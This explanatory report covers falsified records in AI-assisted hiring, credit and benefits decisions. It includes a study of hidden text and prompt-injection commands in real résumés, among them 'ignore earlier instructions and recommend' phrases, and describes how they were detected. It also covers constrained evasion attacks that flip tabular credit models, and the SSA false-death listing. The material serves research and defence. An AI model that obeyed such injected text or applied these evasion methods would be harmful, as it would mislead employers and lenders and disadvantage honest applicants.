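# Decision-support AI and falsified records in hiring, credit and benefits

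## Which records do these systems read, and who can falsify them?

Decision-support AI is software that advises an organisation on whether to interview a job applicant, grant a loan or pay a state benefit. It bases its advice on a record of stored information about the person, such as income, work history or citizenship status. A record is falsified if someone has deliberately put false information in it. Software that works as intended can still give bad advice based on a falsified record, such as recommending a loan for someone who cannot repay it or a refusal for someone who could.

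A single entry can decide a loan application. In an invented example, an applicant states an income of $4,200 a month, but the employer's payroll feed, an electronic report of wages that reaches the lender separately, lists $3,100. The applicant's undisputed debt payments are $1,240 a month, and the lender approves loans when debt payments are at most 36% of income. The ratio is 29.5% (1,240 / 4,200) using the applicant's figure, so the lender approves the loan, but 40% (1,240 / 3,100) using the employer's, so the lender refuses it. The decision changes at an income of about $3,444 (1,240 / 0.36), which lies between the two figures.

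The 36% limit is realistic. Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025), part of the large US mortgage buyer's guide for lenders, gives 36% as the normal maximum for loans that people assess by hand. Borrowers who meet credit-score and savings requirements can go up to 45%, and loans assessed by the company's automated system can go up to 50%. Either of the applicant's possible incomes would pass under the 50% limit, so a lie of this size can change the result only when the applicant's ratio is close enough to the limit.

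### How a record becomes advice

These systems read records from the applicant, from third parties such as employers and credit bureaus, and from official databases. For example, US mortgage lenders can put an application through Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated system, which gives a recommendation on whether the loan meets its criteria. The lender calculates the applicant's income and enters it. If the lender has not entered debts that appear as open accounts on the credit report, the system copies them into the application.

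Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service* (2025) describes an optional check that then compares the lender's income figure with an electronic report from an approved vendor. Depending on the type of income, the report uses data from employers, the borrower's bank account or tax transcripts. The result is "validated", "not validated" or "unable to validate", but the recommendation stays the same because the system keeps using the figure the lender entered. If the application lists $4,200 and the report shows $3,100, the lender would presumably get a "not validated" message and a demand for more documents, along with a recommendation still based on a ratio of 29.5%. The lender must then investigate the contradiction. If the lower income is confirmed before the loan closes, and the ratio rises by more than a set tolerance, the lender must run the application again. Leaving the contradiction to the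 lender is sensible as long as the lender actually investigates it.

Hiring systems have looser inputs. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova and Zelenchuk, 2025) describes an assistant that takes in résumés, screening answers, coding tests and video, builds a profile of the candidate, checks it against public data and produces a score with penalties for risk. A human makes the final decision. The system needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 hours for an experienced recruiter. Some of that saving presumably comes from recruiters spending less time checking documents against each other, which is when a person would be most likely to notice a false one.

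Benefits offices combine what claimants report with records the state already holds. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays about 24.3 million people, and its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) is a good source on the records behind those payments. Universal Credit, for people who are out of work or on low incomes, depends on earnings, savings and who else lives in the household. The State Pension depends on the claimant's National Insurance record of qualifying years.

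Before a model can use these records, someone has to convert them into a row of fields or into text, and some information is lost. A scoring model takes a table with one row per person and one column per fact, and returns a number such as the probability of default. In the loan case, income is a single cell containing 4200. Unless the designers added columns for this information, the row doesn't show who supplied the number or that another source disagreed.

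A language model takes text, so it can receive both incomes and their sources, but applicants can exploit this by writing instructions to the model into a résumé. Its output also varies more. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) had four language models judge résumés in six ways: a verdict of shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four. The format affected how much an extra line on a résumé helped the candidate. For a software engineering job, one of the models, MiniMax-M3, gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72.0. Adding three desirable qualifications raised the score to 81.2, and removing three required ones lowered it to 59.5. When asked only for a verdict, the same model shortlisted every version every time. An applicant who had invented the three additional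 qualifications would therefore have raised the score by about nine points without changing the verdict.

A typed decision model also reads text but writes none. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes a description of the case and a question with a fixed set of options from the calling program, and returns a probability for each option. The company TypeSafe released a commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. For the loan, the question might be whether debt is at most 36% of income. The program could approve the loan whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5, the threshold that *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) uses for such questions, or it could send cases with middling probabilities to a stronger model or a person. There is little evidence from hiring, credit or benefits. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 studies from the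 first days after Jev's release, and the uses they tabulate include spotting scam calls and coding crash reports, but none in those three areas.

In the last step, a rule or a person acts on the system's output. *CredWise* (2026), a research system for credit risk, shows a human reviewer a prediction, the relevant policy text and an explanation, and the reviewer makes the lending decision. This gives limited protection against false records, because the reviewer gets the same false figure as the model, along with a recommendation. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased recommendations from a language model shift the decisions of people who screen résumés.

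### Falsified, mistaken or poisoned

All of this happens at inference time, when an organisation uses a trained model on a case. An attacker can also interfere earlier, during training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this "poisoning", where the attacker controls some of the training data or the model itself. An evasion attack comes after training and changes the input to get the answer the attacker wants. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each: a hiring manager who tampers with the training data so that the model favours certain applicants, and a client who alters an input to force the approval of a loan.

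A false income on a loan form affects the model at inference time, but it differs from typical evasion, in which the attacker makes an input that closely resembles the original and exploits a quirk of the model. An extra $1,100 a month is a substantial change, and it works because any reasonable lending rule treats a higher income as better. A more robust model would therefore approve the loan just as readily, so the remedy has to come from outside the model. False incomes can also affect training over time, because a lender that retrains on past applications will feed last year's false incomes into next year's model, whether or not the applicants intended this.

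A falsified record differs from a mistaken one in intent, which a file rarely shows. DWP classes an overpayment as fraud when the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, when they should have understood that it mattered, and when there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without that evidence or suspicion, the same inaccuracy is claimant error. An overpayment is official error if the department, a local authority or the tax office caused it without anyone else contributing. For the financial year ending in 2026, the department estimated from a sample of claims that it had overpaid 2.2% of spending through fraud, 0.6% through claimant error and 0.4% through official error.

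Nearly a third of the overpaid money involved no suspected deceit. Besides falsified records, the 2.2% includes people who kept quiet about a change and cases in which officials only suspected a motive. How overpayments are classified can greatly affect the total. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the department's headline figure excludes overpayments to people who could not reasonably have known that they should report an improvement in their condition. Those overpayments came to 3.6% of spending on the benefit, more than the 2.3% included in the headline figure.

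Mistakes also leave some claimants underpaid. DWP estimates that official error alone led it to underpay about £1.2 billion, or 0.4% of spending; it reports underpayments caused by claimants' own errors separately. In the State Pension, the largest cause is faulty National Insurance records. Most of the underpayment from those records involves Home Responsibilities Protection, a scheme that from 1978 to 2010 reduced the number of qualifying years that people with caring duties needed. Some people's records lack years of protection they were due. These gaps can arise without anyone lying, but a system that treats the official database as correct would repeat the underpayment until the record was fixed.

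A credit report can also be wrong because it lists a debt that belongs to somebody else. Fannie Mae's rules let the lender delete the debt if somebody notices the error. If the applicant really earns $4,200 a month, a mistaken debt of $273 a month can push their debt-to-income ratio past 36% and lose them the loan.

### Who can write what

Write access to a record is easier to establish than a motive for falsifying it, and Wang and colleagues base their definition of manipulation on access. They divide what a typed decision model reads into the case record and any later entries, and call a source authorised if it may supply or change the facts. A changed decision is legitimate if it traces back to an authorised change of fact, and manipulation otherwise. This definition works well against an outsider who adds comments to a file, but less well for income, because it doesn't depend on whether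 an entry is true. A decision changed by a false wage report would count as legitimate if the employer had the right to report wages. An applicant might also truthfully report a second job that the payroll feed missed, and a resulting change would count as manipulation if the applicant had no right to supply that fact.

Applicants can write their own statements and nearly always want approval, so their lies tend to produce wrongful approvals. They overstate income for a loan and understate it for a benefit. According to DWP, fraud over earnings from work led to Universal Credit overpayments equal to 1.5% of spending. If the loan applicant really earns $3,100 a month, overstating that by $345, about 11%, would have been enough to pass. In hiring, a lie can also harm other applicants, because interview slots are limited and an invented qualification can take one from an honest candidate. Employment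 Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers have added an extra human interview as they adjust to the limits of AI screening. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, ran the survey, which is a better measure of employers' concern about lying than of how much applicants lie.

Employers and other third parties write the records that lenders use to check applicants, which makes their false entries harder to catch. A friendly employer might confirm an invented salary and help a bad loan get approved. An employer might also report less than it pays for reasons unrelated to the loan, perhaps to save on payroll taxes. If an applicant earns $4,200 a month, under-reporting by $756 would turn an approval into a refusal based on the payroll figure, and the applicant would appear to have lied.

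Insiders and intruders can change the stored fields directly. A clerk who takes a bribe may raise a figure, and a colleague with a grudge may lower one, so errors go both ways. In hiring tests by Roy and colleagues, staff who lacked the necessary permission asked a model to shortlist an unqualified candidate or reject a qualified one, but they did not change the facts it read. Editing those facts falls into something of a gap between fields. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity, and Wang and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot alter the record.

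The organisation that holds the record can falsify it too. A mortgage lender enters the income that the automated recommendation relies on, and a lender that wants the sale has a reason to overstate it, which leads to wrongful approval. To counter this, Fannie Mae requires lenders to make binding promises about the loans they deliver, though they may get relief from enforcement on income once an outside report has supported the figure. A benefits agency that wants to save money or defend an earlier decision has the opposite incentive, and a false entry there would tend to cause wrongful refusal. The claimant would struggle to contest it, because the agency's own file is usually the standard for checking everyone else's statements.

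A compromised tool can give the model false data even when the database is correct. It can fetch the correct $4,200 and deliver $3,100, or the reverse, and an official who later opened the file would find nothing wrong. Language models that fetch their own data are exposed to this. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) swapped plausible false answers into web search results, and 14 models passed them on to the user 68.0% of the time on average.

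## What has happened when real records were falsified?

About one résumé in a hundred contains text that the applicant has hidden from human readers. In April 2025 a US government agency entered dates of death for more than 6,000 living immigrants. Researchers and officials have documented both in some detail, but much less is known about how the hidden text affected hiring than about how the false dates of death affected the immigrants.

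### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can read but people cannot see. hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software, supplied the résumés after removing names and contact details. A product that matches applicants to jobs provided 83,277 of them, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases that store job applications, and went back to July 2019.

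An applicant controls everything in a PDF, including text that a reader cannot see. Some applicants typed white text on a white background or shrank the type to about one point. Text can also sit beyond the edge of the page or in a layer that a PDF viewer does not display. Software that extracts the text picks up all of it.

The hidden text was only data, with no instruction to the model, in 90.5% of the cases in the matching product and 95.7% of those in the tracking systems. The most common kind of data was a list of skills, such as "Build Tools: Ant, Maven, Gradle". Other applicants hid certificates or work experience, or copied the job requirements word for word from the advertisement. The remaining cases contained instructions, ranging from "Hire Me" to orders to ignore earlier instructions and recommend the applicant. About 60% of these cases combined several such techniques.

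Hidden text in a résumé is not always false. Zhang and colleagues judged whether a person could see the text and whether it looked like an attempt to influence screening, but they did not check whether the applicant knew Maven. An applicant who has used a tool and lists it in white type to match a keyword search has padded the résumé without lying. Some of these résumés would therefore not count as falsified records under a strict definition. The study's count also leaves out lies written in visible text.

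The applicants were targeting software that sorts applications before a recruiter opens them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such systems usually break a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match the fields against the job's requirements. That would explain why applicants prefer lists to commands, since a skill such as "Python" fits one of these fields and a command such as "Hire Me" doesn't. The practice is older than screening by language models. Résumés from 2019 contained hidden skills and job-related text, which must have been meant mainly for keyword searches.

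### How the researchers found it

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that use the language model GPT-5. The cascade detector first applies fixed rules to flag text smaller than about four points, text whose colour nearly matches the background, and text that leaves almost no visible trace when the page is drawn. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The visual detector gives GPT-5 pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, and has it identify anything in the text that is missing from the pictures.

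Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The researchers then checked a sample of each kind of result by hand:

| Detector results | Résumés | Checked by hand | Hidden manipulation found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the visual detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
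| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, they estimated that 86.1% of the cascade detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% of the visual detector's. The cascade detector's false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks, while the visual detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. The researchers used the cascade detector for the full count because it cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, against 1.3 cents for the visual detector.

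The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of those in the matching product and 0.91% of those in the tracking systems. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, because the detector must have missed some cases. False alarms make that less certain, because they inflate the figure. If 86.1% of all the flags were correct, about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9% of the total, contained real manipulation. Among the résumés that both detectors processed, the cascade detector raised roughly 110 false alarms and missed only 41 cases that the visual detector found.

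It is unclear how much both detectors missed. Finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés is reassuring, but statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, three times the share the detectors found. The check also left out about a quarter of the résumés in the matching product, mainly because the visual detector ran out of time on long files. About 1% is a reasonable estimate of how often applicants use these tricks, but the true rate could be much higher.

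Detectors built for other kinds of text did badly on the same problem. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, two general-purpose tools found only 7% and 5% of them. A third found 87% but flagged so many honest résumés that fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. The test somewhat favoured the new detectors, because both had already flagged all 100 of the manipulated résumés it used. Even so, a tool that looks for commands is poorly suited to detecting hidden text that looks like an ordinary list of skills.

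In the tracking systems, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. If the files are spread evenly over the period, each half-year contains about 8,700 résumés, and the number flagged rose from roughly 60 to 105. Chance would not easily explain either the rise or the fall. In the matching product, the share also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

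Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about attacks on language models encouraged applicants in 2024, and that fear of being caught has discouraged them since. They tested neither explanation, and a change in which employers and job boards supplied the résumés could produce a similar pattern. Their main finding, a noticeable increase, fits 2024 better than 2025. But the number of manipulated résumés in the matching product was still growing, because applications grew faster than the share that were manipulated fell.

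Nobody knows whether the trick worked. The files do not show who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to test hidden text on live hiring systems, where it could have harmed real applicants. Laboratory experiments on résumé-reading models can show that extra text changes a score, but not how often it has led to a job.

Nothing was corrected either. The study did not affect any hiring decision, and the researchers did not contact the applicants. hireEZ, which employs one of the study's co-authors, has since built both detectors into its product, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. If an employer rejected everyone the cascade detector flagged, about one in seven of the rejected applicants would have done nothing wrong.

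### The Social Security death file

An agency that owns a database can falsify thousands of records in a night. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays state pensions and issues the numbers that Americans use as identification. Its master database, the Numident, has an entry for each number, including a field for the date of death. When someone fills in that field, the system automatically copies the entry to the Death Master File, which SSA shares with other agencies and with approved users such as banks and credit bureaus.

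In April 2025 SSA recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead. The agency's watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), reported that SSA did so at the direction of Leland Dudek, then its acting commissioner. The White House put the number at more than 6,300. The immigrants had come to the US on temporary parole, which let them stay for a limited time, and had legally obtained Social Security numbers so that they could work.

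On 7 April Kristi Noem, then secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), asked SSA to stop "convicted criminals" and "suspected terrorists" who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. Dudek agreed that evening in an email that the Social Security Administration (2025) later released under freedom of information law. He wrote that the president's declaration of a southern border emergency obliged SSA to act, and that the Social Security Act gave him broad authority over evidence and eligibility. But the Act contained no way to cancel a number, so he ordered staff to rename the death file the "Ineligible Master File" and add the names to it. He wrote that the "financial lives of those individuals placed on the IMF, will be terminated."

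The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Jeremiah Schofield, a senior SSA official who retired in October 2025. Democratic US senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published his sworn declaration with a longer disclosure that his lawyers wrote, partly from the accounts of anonymous colleagues. According to the disclosure, Schofield's office refused to enter the dates because it had no evidence that anyone had died, and a lawyer in the agency's general counsel's office agreed that the request was illegal. SSA's regulations call for evidence such as a death certificate or a statement from a funeral director.

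While Schofield's office looked for a legal alternative, someone in the chief information officer's department entered the dates of death on the orders of its head, Scott Coulter. Staff there had expected to spend at least a few days reviewing the list, but under pressure from Coulter they finished by the next morning. They found about 40 entries in which details such as the name and date of birth did not match the Social Security number. Their check could show whether an entry belonged to the right person, but the date of death, 8 March 2025 for all the immigrants, was invented.

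Wang and colleagues' definition of manipulation would probably not cover these entries, because SSA owned the field and its acting commissioner ordered the change. The entries were still false, and even after the file was renamed, a bank that looked up one of these people would have found a date of death.

### Who relied on the false deaths

A false death record affects nearly every part of a person's finances. Schofield's disclosure describes frozen bank accounts and credit cards, an immediate end to public benefits, and the loss of the right to work legally. Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* adds that employers, landlords, credit agencies and insurers check the file. Adamczyk (2025), in *The White House moves to cancel thousands of immigrants’ Social Security numbers*, lists medical insurance and pensions among the other possible losses.

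The government gave several reasons for the listing. A DHS email, which the Social Security Administration (2025) also released, described the immigrants as people on the terrorist watch list or with FBI criminal records, whose parole DHS had ended on 8 April. That summer, SSA told its inspector general that it had listed them because their parole had ended. A White House spokeswoman told Axios that removing the financial incentive to stay would encourage illegal immigrants to "self-deport". That last aim depends on banks and employers acting on false death records.

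The list included a 13-year-old, a 14-year-old and two 16-year-olds, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in the disclosure. SSA staff who checked some of the youngest people found no sign of crimes or contact with the police. The disclosure argues that the listing broke both SSA's rules on evidence of death and the Privacy Act, which requires federal agencies to keep records accurate enough to treat people fairly. It also argues that the listing violated a court order limiting access to SSA data by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

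Dudek's legal argument looks weak on accuracy. The lack of a procedure for cancelling a number might be a reason to ask Congress for one, but it does not seem to make it accurate to record a living person as dead. His strongest point is that the law gives the commissioner wide discretion over what counts as evidence. He would still have to explain why that discretion overrides the regulations that set out what evidence of death SSA accepts.

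Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* argues that many of the people affected would be unlikely to leave, because of danger at home or family in the US, and might instead work off the books and stop paying into Social Security. Undocumented immigrants contributed an estimated $25 billion to the program in 2022. Brookings also thought it almost certain that the effort would wrongly include permanent residents and US citizens.

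### Discovery and reversal

The listing became public within days. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* dates the first New York Times report to 10 April. Inside SSA, Schofield's colleagues learned that the dates had been entered because field offices called to ask what to do about people who had come in person but were recorded as dead.

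SSA already had a procedure for "resurrecting" people it had mistakenly listed as dead, and Schofield told the field offices to use it. Each person had to go to an office and prove that they were alive, and could wait weeks for an appointment. By 18 April nearly three dozen people had done so, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. More than 99% of the false death records were still in place then.

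SSA reversed the listing in bulk in early June, about two months after it began. *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions*, by the commercial data vendor Berwyn Group, counted nearly 6,000 deletions from the death file, compared with a weekly average of 200. About 407 of the records added in April were still there. Those might have been people still waiting for removal, or ordinary deaths that entered the file at the same time. In July, SSA's new commissioner, Bisignano (2025), told the Senate that the immigrants were no longer in the file.

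But they did not get their old records back. From 23 June, SSA added an indicator to each record, which means that the number may have been properly issued but its holder has no current immigration status. KFF Health News' *Social Security ‘Resurrects’ Immigrants From Death List; Benefits Still Blocked* reports that an unnamed official told the New York Times the indicator would achieve the same goal by warning others that the person might not be eligible for services. The indicator at least describes the reason for the restriction, so someone can dispute it by showing their immigration status. SSA told its employees to direct people who asked about the indicator to a DHS app.

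### The alleged list of 2.7 million

According to Schofield's disclosure, in late April 2025 DHS sent SSA a much larger list, with 2.7 million more people to mark as dead. A colleague checked 25 names at random. None was dead, and the vast majority were US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Schofield recalls that only two needed further investigation to establish whether they were in the country illegally.

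The sample is small, but if 23 of the 25 people in it were in the US lawfully, then probably at least about 74% of the people on the full list, or two million, were too. DHS may have had information that SSA lacked, particularly about criminal records, which SSA's data could not confirm or rule out. But a criminal record would not make a false death date accurate, and a list made up mostly of citizens and permanent residents would not fit Noem's description of people who were in the country illegally.

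Schofield says he refused to mark these people as dead, and that he and his colleagues suggested an indicator instead. In May he listened on speakerphone as Jon Koval, who had moved from the DOGE team at SSA to DHS, explained the purpose of the list. According to Schofield, Koval said people marked as dead would either leave the country or go to a government office, where immigration officers could detain them. Schofield's sworn, firsthand account is much stronger evidence than rumour, but it is still one person's account of a phone call, and the published version blacks out the name of a colleague who was also in the room.

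SSA's denial does not contradict most of this account. An SSA official said that the agency had not added the 2.7 million names to the death file, according to the Miami Herald's *Social Security Denies Claim It Falsely Classified 2.7M People as Dead*, and Bisignano told a House hearing on 10 June 2026 that the plan had not materialised (FedScoop, 2026). Schofield agrees that it had not happened by the time he left. The dispute is over whether DHS asked for the names to be added and why, and searching the file cannot settle that.

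### Living people recorded as dead by mistake

SSA also records about 8,000 living people as dead by accident each year, according to the Social Security Advisory Board, which studies how the agency runs its programmes. The April 2025 listing therefore added about as many false deaths at once as these accidents add in nine months.

A newer, higher count comes from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). It reports that SSA posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong. It is unclear whether the 12,504 include the immigrants. If they do, the immigrants account for half of the year's errors, and if not, SSA accidentally recorded over 50% more false deaths than the Advisory Board's usual figure.

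Some people are wrongly recorded as dead because an employee types the wrong number, and others because of a false report from a relative, a bank, another agency or someone who manages the person's benefits. The inspector general also examined a random sample of false deaths recorded between 2020 and 2024 that SSA had later removed. In 45% of the corrections, employees had not documented why SSA recorded the death or why they removed it. SSA therefore often cannot tell whether a false death record began with an honest mistake or a lie.

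A false death record does much the same harm to the person whether it is deliberate or accidental, but the remedy can differ. SSA could undo the April listing in bulk because the names came on a single list and shared one invented date. Accidental errors are scattered among millions of genuine deaths, and the agency may learn of one only when the person affected complains.

### The record clean-up

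The Social Security Administration (SSA) has since changed far more records than these. According to its October news release, *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026), the agency has corrected nearly 15% of all active Social Security numbers since the start of the Trump administration. It has added 17 million missing dates of death, using its own systems and State Department data, and filled in missing citizenship information on about 25 million records, using a DHS service that checks immigration status. It is also correcting another 8.5 million records whose citizenship status it considers wrong.

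Some of the new death dates are probably invented too. Schofield describes a project in spring 2025 to add dates to more than three million records of people who would have been over about 115. SSA staff screened the list for anyone who might be alive, but they had no evidence of when the others had died. They planned to wait two to four weeks after a test run to see whether any living people complained, but Dudek ordered them to go ahead without waiting. Nearly all of these people must be dead, so the wrong dates hardly matter to a bank checking for identity theft, but they would mislead anyone using the file to study how long people live.

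SSA has good reason to fill gaps in the database, since doing so should prevent some fraud. But its release gives no error rate for the changes and does not mention the April 2025 listing. Robles (2026) reported in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files* that at least one group had raised concerns about the work. A mistake in the citizenship field could cause someone to lose a benefit or a job, and even a 0.1% error rate across the 25 million updated records would affect 25,000 people.

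SSA also says it has introduced stronger controls against manual data entry errors. Those should catch some mistyped numbers, but they would not have stopped the April listing, which the agency's own leadership ordered as a batch. SSA already had a rule on paper against entering a date of death without evidence of the death. A useful safeguard would be for the system itself to enforce that rule on everyone, including the commissioner.

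### How many of the deciding systems were AI?

The decisions that relied on the death file seem to have been simple look-ups, in which a bank or benefits agency checked a Social Security number against the file and acted if it found a match. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* describes financial institutions using the file this way to verify identities and deaths. Some of them may also feed it into AI models that look for fraud, but the documents on this case do not mention this.

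In the résumé case, hidden text from 2019 would mostly have gone to keyword searches, while some of the text from 2024 and 2025 must have reached language models. The data do not show which résumés went to which kind of system. The other case involved look-ups, as far as anyone has documented. No one has shown in either case that an AI model gave different advice because of a false record.

These cases therefore provide little evidence of how often falsified records mislead AI. They better show how false values get into files and how hard they are to remove, which matters whatever software reads them. A model that took a date of death from the Numident would receive the same false date as a bank, but it might give the date less weight if other information suggested the person was alive.

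Look-ups also cause harm that people notice. Someone whose bank account is frozen will ask why, and a clerk can find the entry responsible. A job applicant whose score fell a few points because of a false entry would get an ordinary rejection and have no particular reason to ask about the record. Known cases therefore probably over-represent simple systems, and the lack of documented AI cases is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

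## How small a change to a table can flip a scoring model?

In the loan example, raising the reported monthly income by 11%, from $3,100 to $3,445, was enough for approval. The annual income on the form has to rise as well, from $37,200 to $41,340, or the two figures won't match.

Anyone who knows the 36% limit can work this out on paper. It is harder with a trained scoring model because the model combines dozens of fields and has a different tipping point for each applicant, so researchers use software to search for evasion attacks. Most credit models have done badly in these tests, although the attacks often had more freedom than a real applicant would.

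### The search for a flipped decision

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe the search as an optimisation problem. A record is a list of numbers, x. The model gives each possible outcome a score and picks the highest. The attacker looks for a change, δ, that makes the model pick the wrong outcome for the altered record x + δ, on two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ satisfies Ω

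The first condition keeps the size of the change, ‖δ‖, within a limit, ε. The second requires the altered record to follow Ω, a set of rules that every genuine record follows. Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that flips the decision. In the loan example, the applicant cannot change the debt payments, which come from a credit report, so the smallest δ is an extra $345 a month.

Changes in dollars, percentages and years need a common scale before they can be combined. One method is to rescale each field so that its lowest value in the data is 0 and its highest is 1. The size of a change to a record is then either the largest change in any single field or the straight-line distance between the old and new records.

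Small changes to several fields can add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of ten fields, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.5 and adds the results. Raising every field by 0.1 raises the score by 0.5 (10 × 0.5 × 0.1), as much as moving one field from its lowest value in the data to its highest. Most modern models don't have fixed weights like these, but an attacker with access to the model can calculate its gradient, which is how the score responds to a tiny change in each field. The attacker changes the fields slightly in the direction that most improves the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

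### Why tables are harder to attack than images

Most research on evasion attacks has dealt with images and text. An attacker can change any pixel in a photograph slightly without changing what people see. Tables have stricter rules, which Simonetto and colleagues sort into four types. The attacker cannot change some fields, such as an interest rate that the lender sets. Others have limits, so an income cannot be negative. Fields also have data types, so a loan might run for 36 or 60 months but not for 41.3. Finally, some fields have to agree. Annual income should be twelve times monthly income, and the debt-to-income ratio should equal debt payments divided by income.

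The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which the researchers published in 2024, builds these rules into the search. It starts with a fast gradient method that deducts a penalty when a record breaks a rule, with larger penalties for larger breaches. After each step, the software recalculates any field that an equation defines, so raising monthly income also raises annual income. If progress stalls, it halves the step size.

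When the gradient method fails on a record, the attack switches to a slower genetic algorithm. The algorithm creates many altered versions of the record, keeps those that come closest to flipping the decision with a small change and no broken rules, and combines them to produce the next generation.

One test used real loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched individual borrowers with lenders. Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network to predict which loans would go bad. On unaltered records, the networks caught between 66.4% and 69.5% of the bad loans. After the attack altered those loans' records, four networks caught less than 8%, and one of the four caught none. The fifth, STG, still caught 53.6%, possibly because it learns to rely on a limited set of fields.

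An older gradient attack that also accounted for the rules had not lowered any of the five networks' results on these loans. Testing with that attack alone would have made all five look safe, so passing such a test is good evidence of safety only if the attack is strong.

### Why ignoring the rules makes models look safer

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) then used the CAA in *Tabular Bench* to test more than 200 models on five tasks, including the Lending Club loans. Accuracy on unaltered records was a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. For models trained in the ordinary way on the loan data, the correlation between the two was 0.15.

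They also found that testing with attacks that ignore the rules overstates a model's robustness. Such attacks have more freedom, but the benchmark counts an altered record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, on the reasoning that an organisation's checks would catch it. The attacks produce records like the one with $3,445 a month and $37,200 a year, and these count as attacks the model withstood. A study that instead counted such records as successes would make models look weaker than they are.

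These rules test only whether a record is consistent with itself. An income of $3,445 a month and $41,340 a year passes all of them, even if the employer's payroll feed lists $3,100.

Lending Club approved every loan in the data and later wrote off the bad ones, which Simonetto and colleagues sometimes call "rejected". The experiments therefore show how to disguise a borrower who went on to default. Applicants whom the company turned down may have had quite different records.

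### Tabular foundation models

More recent work has tested tabular foundation models, which are trained on large numbers of artificial tables and can then score a new kind of table without further training. A lender would supply a reference table of past loans with known outcomes, and the model would compare a new applicant with those. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that one such model, TabPFNv2, behaves much like a weighted vote among past cases that resemble the new one. A false income would therefore affect the score by changing which past borrowers the applicant resembles.

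Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the CAA against TabPFNv2 and a similar model, TabICL. On the Lending Club data, the attack cut the share of bad loans that TabPFNv2 caught from 59.7% to 9.0%, and TabICL's share from 59.6% to 10.2%. The share caught by XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, fell from 67.9% to 10.3%. Halving or doubling the attacker's budget made little difference to the results for TabPFNv2 or TabICL on these loans, which suggests that most of the flips needed only a small part of that budget.

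The attacks assumed full access to the model and its reference table, which an ordinary applicant would not have. But an attacker can design the altered records on a different model and hope they work on the target. Records designed to fool VIME, one of the neural networks, cut TabPFNv2's share to 9.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did. Records designed to fool STG cut it only to 52.1%.

The attacker could also build a copy of TabPFNv2 with a different reference table. The attack still hid 32.6% of the bad loans when the copy used other loans from the same source, and 46.0% when it used a tenth of the real table. Both shares are lower than in the main results, so an outsider would probably do less damage than those results suggest.

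### Attacks compared with random noise

Even a random change to a record might flip some decisions. To measure this, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared an evasion attack with random noise of the same maximum size, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations per field. They used two sets of network traffic data, in which the models had to tell harmless connections from malicious ones, and repeated each test five times.

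On one dataset, at a budget of 0.2, the attack flipped 38 percentage points more of TabPFN-2.5's correct decisions than noise did. Against TabICL, the gap was 35 points at the smallest budget but less than one point at the largest, because noise alone flipped nearly as many decisions. On the other dataset, at the largest budget, the attack flipped 64.7% of XGBoost's correct decisions and noise flipped 26.1%. Without the comparison to noise, all of these flips would have seemed to be caused by the attack.

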